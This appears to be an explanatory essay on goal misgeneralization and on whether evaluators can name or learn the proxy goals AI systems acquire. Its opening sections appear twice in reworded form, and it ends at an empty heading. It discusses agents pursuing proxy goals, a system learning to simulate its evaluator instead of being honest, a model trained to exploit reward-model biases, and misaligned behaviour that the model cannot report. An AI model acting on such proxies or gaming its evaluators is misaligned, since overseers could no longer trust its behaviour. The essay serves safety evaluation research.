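# Concepts humans lack words for and concepts humans cannot learn: which one blocks the testing of AI goals

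## Unnamed concepts, unlearnable concepts and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives an AI system points for some outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the system to collect more points. Developers choose the rule to stand for the goal they want the system to pursue, called the intended goal. But training can only shape behaviour in the situations that come up in training, where a different goal may earn nearly the same points. If that other goal departs from the intended one elsewhere, it is a proxy goal. Before anyone relies on the system, an evaluator (the person or team that tests it and judges its behaviour) would like to know which proxy goals it may have picked up.

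Part of the difficulty may lie with people rather than machines. A concept here is a way of sorting cases that a person or a machine uses to predict, judge or act. A trained system may use concepts that people have no word for, and perhaps some that people could not learn even from a good teacher. These are separate problems, and it matters which one an evaluator faces.

### The CoinRun experiment

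A standard example of a proxy goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent, meaning the trained system, receives only the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

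In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment, training an agent in the same way and testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%, because moving right reaches many coins by accident. The 3.63-point difference plausibly reflects the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their runs differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

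This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from failures in which the system stops doing anything sensible, and they give a formal test. Let τ be the path that the system follows in the new situation. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over the possible goals, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability if the system is following a fixed rule with no goal. The system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). The test worked well in a small grid world. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. The researchers concede that the computation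 is intractable for large environments, so in practice people judge by looking at the system's behaviour.

They also state two conditions without which goal misgeneralization cannot arise. The training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that break in any new place. And there must be some proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later. Almost every real task meets both conditions. They are not sufficient, however. Whether a system in fact learns the proxy depends mostly on what the network and the training procedure find easy to learn, and proxies are often easier: they may rest on simpler features, or pay off more often along the way. (A feature is a property of inputs that a model responds to, often found as a pattern in its internal activity.)

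Moving the coin exposed the failure but did not show which proxy the agent had learned. Its behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall at the end". To tell these apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one trained system had thus learned different proxies, and the test with the moved coin had caught the failure before anyone had worked this out. The researchers had a large advantage in designing that test, because they had fixed the coin's position themselves and so knew what to vary.

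Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All the examples she found came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems, and some had very crude differences between training and test. They also showed only behaviour, so nobody could say what goal the system had learned, if any. This second limitation need not matter much to an evaluator, because Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization without any inner goal. It occurs when a system in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some unintended goal and not with the intended one. "Goal" has only that behavioural sense in what follows. The objection that the set-ups are artificial is harder to answer, because CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralization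 can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

Language models can also learn proxy goals outside games. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

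### Listing proxies and testing for them

An evaluator might try to guard against all this by enumeration, which means listing in advance the proxy goals the system might have adopted and testing for each. For CoinRun, the list would include "move right" and "move to the wall". Each test needs a separating input, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. To test for "move right", the evaluator could use a level with the coin halfway along, since no number of runs with the coin at the far end would distinguish that proxy from the intended goal.

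*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy (way of acting) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training only on such levels never gives a reason to abandon the proxy. Nearly the same holds when levels that separate the goals are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels separate the goals, and training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the levels that do not separate the goals and at most 1 on each level that does, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. If a share β of deployment levels separate the goals, and following the proxy loses more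 than C on each, the policy's average return in deployment is more than βC below the best.

The experiments are consistent with this, though the threshold varies. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the upper right corner, they varied the cheese's position within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

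*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains the related general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. For example, if the reward follows the verdicts of an evaluation procedure, a system may learn to simulate the procedure instead of learning to be honest, even if every verdict during training was correct.

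An evaluator can get separating inputs in two ways. In a test built from a description, the evaluator can state the proxy in words and uses that description to write or choose the inputs. For example, anyone who suspects that the agent is "just going right" can design a level with the coin on the left. In a test built from examples, the evaluator picks the inputs by sorting or searching cases, without stating the proxy in words.

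In a small experiment with the game CoinRun, a person could identify the intended goal by choosing between examples instead of describing it. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and used an algorithm to produce two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training data. A person could then pick the right one by comparing two game images, one typical of each candidate. After that one choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The algorithm is proprietary to the company that employs two of the researchers. Anybody could have put the difference between the images into words, so it is still unknown whether this method works for goals that people cannot describe.

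Another way to avoid naming a proxy is to try every combination. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs from 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the others. Brown and Young did not have to guess a proxy beforehand, but they did have to decide that colours and shapes were the things to combine, which is easy in a maze with 24 objects and much harder for a system that reads and writes text.

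Guessing which proxy an agent had learned would have been unreliable even with features as simple as shape and colour. Brown and Young found that shape tended to drive their agents' choices more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. An evaluator who knew only one of these results would have ranked the wrong proxy first in the other experiment.

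Enumeration can also fail for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal square, always in the same corner, without stepping into lava. Its human-readable policy amounted to keeping an empty space on the left and not stepping into lava. Although those words are all ordinary, I doubt that many evaluators would have thought to list that policy in advance.

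## Unnamed concepts, unlearnable concepts and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by reward. The system acts, a scoring rule gives points for some outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the system to earn more points. Developers choose the rule to stand for an intended goal, the one they want the system to pursue. But training can only shape behaviour in the situations that come up in training, and a different goal may earn nearly the same points in those situations. If that goal departs from the intended one in other situations, it is a proxy goal. Before anyone relies on the system, an evaluator (the person or team that tests it and judges its behaviour) would like to know which proxy goals it may have learned.

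Part of the difficulty may come from the limits of people rather than machines. A concept here is a way of sorting cases that a person or a machine uses to predict, judge or act. A trained system may sort cases in ways people have no word for, and perhaps in ways people could not learn even from a good teacher. These are separate problems, and it matters which one an evaluator faces.

### The CoinRun experiment

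*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard case of a proxy goal. It uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent (the trained system, which receives only the pixels on the screen) starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

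Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, reran the experiment and reported exact figures. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose at random among three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50%, since an agent that heads right hits many coins by accident. The remaining 3.63 points plausibly reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored their runs differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

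This failure is called goal misgeneralization. A system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from failures in which the system stops doing anything sensible, and they give a formal test based on the path τ that the system follows in the new situation. In this test, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the system is following some fixed rule that has no goal. The system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). The test worked well in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it struck a memorised route. The researchers concede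 that the computation is intractable for large environments, so in practice people judge by looking at what the system does.

They also state two conditions without which goal misgeneralization cannot arise. The training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that break in any new place. And there must be some proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later. Almost every real task meets both conditions. They are not sufficient, however. Whether a system in fact learns the proxy depends mostly on what the network and the training procedure favour, and proxies are often easier to learn: they may rest on simpler features, or pay off more often along the way. (A feature is a property of inputs that a model responds to. Researchers often find features as patterns in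 the model's internal activity.)

Moving the coin exposed the failure but did not show which proxy the agent had learned, since both "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" fitted its behaviour. To tell these apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies, and the moved coin had revealed the failure before anyone had worked this out. The researchers had a large advantage, though, because they had fixed the coin's position themselves and so knew what to vary.

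Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. The known examples all came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems, and some had very crude differences between training and test. They also showed only behaviour, so nobody could say what goal the system had learned, if any. This objection about behaviour need not matter much to an evaluator, because *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon without any inner goal. It occurs when a system's behaviour in a new setting is consistent with some unintended goal and not with the intended one, although the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. From here on, "goal" has only that behavioural sense. The objection about artificial set-ups is harder to answer, because CoinRun proves that goal misgeneralization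 can happen but not how often it does.

Proxy goals also appear outside games. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When the next expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

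### Listing proxies and testing for them

An evaluator could try to guard against this by enumeration, which means listing in advance the proxy goals the system might have adopted and testing for each. For CoinRun, the list would include "move right" and "move to the wall". Each test needs a separating input, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. For "move right", a level with the coin off to one side of the direct route is a separating input. Repeatedly running a level with the coin at the far end would not help, because both goals call for the same behaviour there.

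Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy (way of acting) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training on such levels never penalises the proxy. Training can also end with a policy that follows the proxy if levels that distinguish the goals are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels distinguish the goals, and training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each level that distinguishes the goals and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. If a share β of the levels in deployment distinguish the goals, and the policy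 loses more than C on each, its average return there is more than βC below the best.

The experiments are consistent with this, though the threshold varies. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, they varied the cheese's position within a growing region around the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

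*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains the related general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. For example, if the reward depends on the verdicts of an evaluation procedure, a system may learn to simulate the procedure instead of to be honest, even if every verdict during training was correct.

An evaluator can find separating inputs in two ways. In a test built from a description, the evaluator can state the proxy in words and uses that statement to write or choose the inputs. For example, someone who suspects that the agent is just going right can design a level with the coin on the left. In a test built from examples, the evaluator picks the inputs by sorting or searching cases, without stating the proxy in words.

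CoinRun provides a small example of how people can specify a goal by choosing between examples instead of describing it. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and used an algorithm to produce two candidate reward functions. A person could then choose the right one by comparing two game images, one typical of each candidate. With that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and two of the researchers work for the company behind it. More seriously, anybody could have put the difference between the images into words, so we can't infer from this result whether the method would work when nobody can.

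Another way to avoid naming a proxy is to try every combination. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages of training. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, with 100 runs per pair. When they gave each object a single score based on some of the pairs, the scores predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the others. The researchers didn't have to guess a proxy beforehand, but they did have to decide to combine colours and shapes. Choosing what to combine is easy in a maze with 24 objects and much harder for a system that reads and writes text.

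Guessing would have worked badly even in the maze. Brown and Young found that shape tended to drive their agents' choices more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. An evaluator who knew only one of these results could easily have ranked the wrong proxy first.

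Enumeration can also fail because evaluators don't think of a possibility, even when they have the words for it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a goal, always in the same corner, on a grid with lava in it. The agent's policy was in a form that people can read, and it amounted to keeping an empty space on the left and not stepping into the lava. Few evaluators would have written that down in advance, although it takes only ordinary words to describe.

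A proxy may also lie between the goals that people would think to list. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. The training episodes were so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples, though it still collected some. Its behaviour fell somewhere between "shields always" and "shields while there are monsters". English has no word for a goal between these two, but a sentence or two is enough to describe it.

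### Four things a person can do with a concept

The shield example shows that having a word for a concept is different from being able to explain it. Two further abilities are sorting new cases by the concept and reasoning with it. A person who can sort new cases can tell whether a case they have not met before falls under the concept. A person who can reason with the concept can work out what follows if a case falls under it, or what a system that relies on it would do next.

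Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, treats two roles of concepts as essential, and these correspond roughly to sorting and reasoning. Someone who has learned a concept can decide fairly competently whether it applies to an object, and can perform certain tasks with it. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums that she has never seen. She may manage positive numbers and fail with negative ones, so learning comes in degrees. Freiesleben also notes that a concept can be defined by pointing to its instances or by stating the properties an instance must have. Tests built from examples differ from tests built from descriptions in a similar way. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. That criterion is too coarse for testing AI goals because it requires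 both using a concept and talking about it, and the hard cases may be those where a person can do only one.

An unnamed concept is one for which people have no word or short phrase. The lack of a name does not by itself stop people from describing the concept at length, sorting cases by it or reasoning with it. If a concept is unlearnable, people lose at least the ability to sort cases by it. It can still have a name, since anyone can label a pattern inside a network without being able to recognise the cases that activate it. Proposals to coin new words for machine concepts therefore have to do more than supply the words.

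People had a concept of the smell of rain on dry ground well before they had a common word for it. Isabel Bear and Richard Thomas, chemists at the Australian research organisation CSIRO, described the smell in *Nature* on 7 March 1964. The word "petrichor", from the Greek for stone and for the blood of the gods, dates from their work, according to CSIRO's *The smell of rain how our scientists invented a new word*. Scientists and perfumers had known the scent since the late 1800s, as The Scientist's *An Earthy-Smelling Substance, 1964* reports. The chemists' title used the label "argillaceous" (clay-like) odour, but there was no everyday word for the smell. People could still recognise it on a new occasion, tell a friend what they meant, and conclude that rain had fallen nearby.

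### What "unlearnable" means

Calling a concept unlearnable means little unless we specify who is trying to learn it, how much time they have and what help they get. Whether someone can apply the same concept may depend on the time and aids available. Most adults can define a prime number, for example, but hardly anyone can tell just by looking whether a twelve-digit number is prime. A patient person with a pencil and enough time can work it out, and a calculator makes the work faster.

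Research on machines has the same problem defining "capable". Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well quickly, relative to training it from scratch. A person's ability to learn a concept should be defined similarly, with teaching in place of tuning and an explicit limit on the amount of teaching.

Here, a concept is unlearnable if people cannot come to apply it reliably, even with teaching, examples, and a stated set of aids and amount of time. "People" means capable adults who might serve as evaluators, and "reliably" means on cases that were not in the lessons. An aid may enlarge a case, slow it down or lay it out differently, but it may not give the verdict, because the person would then be reading the answer instead of applying the concept. On this definition, a failed attempt to teach a concept is evidence only that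 people cannot learn it with the aids and time they were given, and a better aid may make it learnable. Some philosophers have argued for a stronger kind of limit, that some concepts are beyond any human mind, whatever the help. Freiesleben treats it as an open question whether people can in principle understand the non-human concepts that neural networks use. But a concept can stop an evaluator with a deadline even if people could learn it with more time or better aids.

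The question about AI goals therefore has two parts. The first is whether evaluators fail to list a proxy because they lack a word for the concept behind it or because they could not learn the concept. The second is which of those gaps explains a failure to test for a proxy. The answers may differ, because an evaluator can find a separating input without being able to say what it separates.

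## The view that people lack the words

On one view, the most important gap is in vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines categorize the world differently, and that people should coin new words for the machines' concepts. Their position paper is about understanding and controlling AI systems in general, but the argument applies directly to proxy goals, because an evaluator who has no word for the concept behind a proxy is unlikely to list that proxy.

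### Overlapping sets of concepts

Hewitt and colleagues call the set of concepts that people have H and the set that machines have M. The sets overlap, but each contains concepts that the other lacks. Their example of a concept in M but not in H comes from the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised observers because top human players would not usually have played it, and AlphaGo went on to win. The program may have chosen the move because it recognised a general pattern on the board that people have not yet identified. People may be able to learn such a concept, since four top grandmasters have learned new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero.

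Even concepts that humans and machines seem to share probably differ on close inspection. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment_M instead, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs systematically from the human one. The same assumption could spoil a list of proxy goals. An evaluator might write down "be polite", test for politeness in the ordinary sense, and miss a system that pursues something close but not identical to it.

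A good word also has a useful level of detail. The complete calculation inside a network is exact, but people do not understand the network by reading it. At the other extreme, "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too broad to help anyone decide when to trust the program. Words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes, because people drop words that are too specific to reuse or too general to inform. An entry on a list of proxies must likewise be precise enough for an evaluator to work out in which situations the proxy and the intended goal would lead to different behavior.

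Hewitt and colleagues assume that H and M differ and do not try to measure the difference. One objection is that the difference will disappear by itself, because larger models trained on more data keep acquiring human concepts. They reply that the gap could seem to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen once machines outperform them. They also expect adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them) to persist. Both replies are forecasts, but an evaluator testing a current system needs only the weaker claim that some difference exists now.

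### Teaching a model a new word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. Hewitt and colleagues propose neologism embedding learning, which creates a new word by learning one new embedding.

First, the researchers add a word w to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, E_w, which they can copy from an existing word. Next, they write prompts that use w in ordinary sentences, and pair each prompt x with a chosen response y_c, which fits the concept, and a rejected response y_r, which does not. Finally, they freeze the rest of the model and adjust only E_w to minimise the average of a loss L(x, y_c, y_r) over all the pairs. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In early trials both responses became less probable and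 the model's text degenerated, so the researchers added a term that rewards making the chosen response more probable in absolute terms. Because only E_w changes, the model behaves as before on any prompt that does not contain w.

The pairs determine what the word means. If people pick them to illustrate a human concept, the word conveys that concept to the model. If the pairs instead depend on the model's own behaviour, the word may stand for a machine concept, which people can then explore by using the word in prompts.

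Hewitt and colleagues tried both directions with Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. To teach it about length, they had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer 700 instructions and revise its responses until they were 400–600 or 600–1,000 words long. The revised responses were the chosen ones, and Gemini's first attempts were the rejected ones. The new word replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a given length. On new instructions, the original Gemma never met either length requirement, and one tiramisu recipe was 344 words too short. With the new word, many of its responses had the right length.

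To make responses more diverse, the researchers trained a new word on pairs in which the chosen response differed from earlier ones. They then asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9 and calculated the chance that repeated guesses would include a given correct answer. For uniformly random guesses, that chance is 1 − (8/9)^10, or 69%, within 10 guesses and over 99% within 40. Without the word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance, averaged over the possible answers, was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The word increased that chance substantially.

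Only the experiment on response quality trained a word for a machine's concept, to convey it to humans. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the word, good_M, with the highest-rated response to each instruction as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. They then asked for responses that were "extremely good_M" and "extremely not good_M", which Gemma rated 3.8 and 3.2 on average. Training had not included the negated phrase, so the word could combine with ordinary English to some extent. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses.

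A difference of 0.6 points is small, though Gemma's strong tendency to give 4 out of 5 limited how large it could be. A more serious weakness is that people already have words for length and diversity, and perhaps for most of good_M. The "extremely good_M" recipe was effusive and used rich language, qualities that are easy to describe in English. A trained vector can evidently work as a word in a prompt, but none of the three concepts is clearly one that people lacked words for.

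### Asking the model what the word means

If a new word does stand for an unfamiliar concept, people still have to find out what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what the word meant and called its answer a self-verbalization. Because a model can make up an explanation, they also introduced a check called plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measures whether the behaviour stays the same.

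Their most striking case began as an informal experiment. They trained a word on single-sentence answers, using a newer model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and asked the model for ten synonyms. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". "Lack" seemed to have little to do with brevity, but they put it in place of the trained word anyway and followed each question with "Give me a lack answer." Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The drop was about 65% of the gap between Gemma's original average and that of the training answers, which was 1.2 sentences. "Lack" also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

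Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that causes similar behaviour in machines. Plug-in evaluation confirmed that "lack" affected the models in roughly the right way. It did not test whether the word would help a person, and it would probably have misled an evaluator. Told that a system was aiming for "lack" answers, an evaluator might have suspected it of withholding information and tested for that instead of brevity.

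The researchers then trained words for seven concepts, with 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. For each word, they asked Gemma for synonyms and asked it twelve open-ended questions. A larger model condensed Gemma's answers into one longer description. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's default behaviour and the training examples each version closed.

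| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, and single synonyms did much worse. The clearest failure was the trained word that made Gemma use "like" more often. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the larger model may have picked up "like" from how Gemma wrote its answers, rather than from what they said about the trained word. If so, Gemma displayed a simple verbal habit without describing it.

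A high score does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made the answers more wrong than the training examples were. Its instructions included giving random words, misspellings or refusals. Since the test measures only how wrong the answers are, a description can score well by producing a different kind of wrong answer from those in the training examples.

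Some of the odd synonyms may reflect the embeddings' starting points as much as any concept the model had learned. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the embedding for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The embedding for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

Another experiment came closer to a concept that people lack. The researchers trained a word on answers that had a higher average probability than a reference answer, as calculated by a stronger Gemini model. When they used the word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this standard, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. People can define this concept in a sentence, and a computer can calculate the probabilities, but a person would probably struggle to tell by eye which of two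 answers qualified. If so, people lack the ability to sort cases by the concept, and a new word would not give them that ability.

### What a language model can put into words

Self-verbalization works only if a model's internal representation of a concept can influence the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) investigates which representations can do this, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes that model.

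Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its activity is a vector h. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would affect the final layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J. The lens then computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h)),

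where norm rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the resulting list contains the words that h generally inclines the model to say, now or later.

Each token therefore has its own direction in the space of possible activity. Combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds no more than a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

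This small part strongly affects what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically carried 6–7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. As it did so, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainders did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

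The model still uses information outside the J-space. In one task, the researchers gave it a passage with lines of roughly equal width. The model continued the passage and broke the lines at about the right place, but no character count appeared in the J-space. When they asked how many characters a line had, the count did appear there, and changing it changed the answer. In another experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

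A model can therefore act on information that it cannot currently report. People still have words for that information, since "46 characters" is plain English. An evaluator who asks a system about its goals could likewise miss a proxy because the system cannot report it, even if the proxy has an ordinary name. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic.

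The lens is also poorly suited to finding unnamed concepts because it can only return tokens already in the vocabulary. For example, "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model's behaviour) appears as two separate tokens that the reader has to combine. The researchers have built extensions that can return longer words, such as "photosynthesis", and short phrases, but these still use existing language. Sometimes the researchers cannot make sense of the top tokens, and they do not know whether this is due to noise, concepts without a single-token name or meaningful content that they fail to recognise. If the model has concepts that people have no words for, some of these unreadable lists may be traces of them, but there is not yet a way to tell.

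### Whether a long description would do

Even if people have no word for a concept, they may be able to describe it at length. New knowledge is often a longer combination of familiar ideas, so perhaps researchers need only better ways to translate machine concepts into ordinary language. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues agree that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, although the description might be long and cumbersome. But they argue that without a concise word people cannot communicate efficiently or build further concepts. Someone who had no word for a house would have to describe one at every mention, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

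An evaluator has to write each entry on a list of proxies only once, so using a paragraph instead of a short word would be no great burden. Long descriptions also closed 83% of the gap on average for the seven concepts, which supports using them, at least for concepts that people already have. A short word may be more useful when people are thinking of proxies to list. They probably do this by combining concepts that they can handle easily, and a concept that takes a page to describe is less likely to come to mind. None of these experiments tested that.

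A description in existing words could also turn into a long list of cases and exceptions. It would express the concept in principle, but an evaluator could not keep it in mind well enough to judge a new case.

### What a new word would add to a list of proxy goals

Hewitt and colleagues distinguish two problems that arise when machines have concepts that people do not: people cannot refer to these concepts concisely, and they do not understand them. The researchers acknowledge that a new word solves only the first problem. For the second, they borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can, with help, learn what lies just beyond their present ability. A new word is useful for concepts within that range. If a concept is out of everyone's reach, people can use a word for it but still not understand it.

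Suppose that developers want a system to give helpful answers and use Gemma's ratings as the reward. An evaluator can list the obvious proxy, "give answers that Gemma rates highly", without any new vocabulary, but may not know what those answers have in common. A word like good_M would help, because the evaluator could combine it with ordinary words and ask for answers that are good_M but unhelpful. Any such answer would point to a case in which a system could satisfy the proxy without achieving the intended goal.

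But the word would not have suggested the proxy. The researchers could train good_M because they already had Gemma's ratings, which sorted the responses into chosen and rejected. An evaluator who does not know what proxy to look for cannot sort examples this way. The method also requires a system that takes words as input, which rules out the CoinRun agent. And a model's consistent response to a new word is evidence that it can use the concept when asked, but not that it pursues the concept as a goal.

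The Jacobian lens can suggest entries for a list without a set of sorted examples. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model deliberately trained to satisfy the biases of the models that score responses during training. The lens produced words including "reward" and "bias", which would have given an evaluator a good idea of what to test for. Both are ordinary English words, so this result is little evidence of how well the lens would work on a proxy that has no name.

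## The view that some concepts cannot be learned by people

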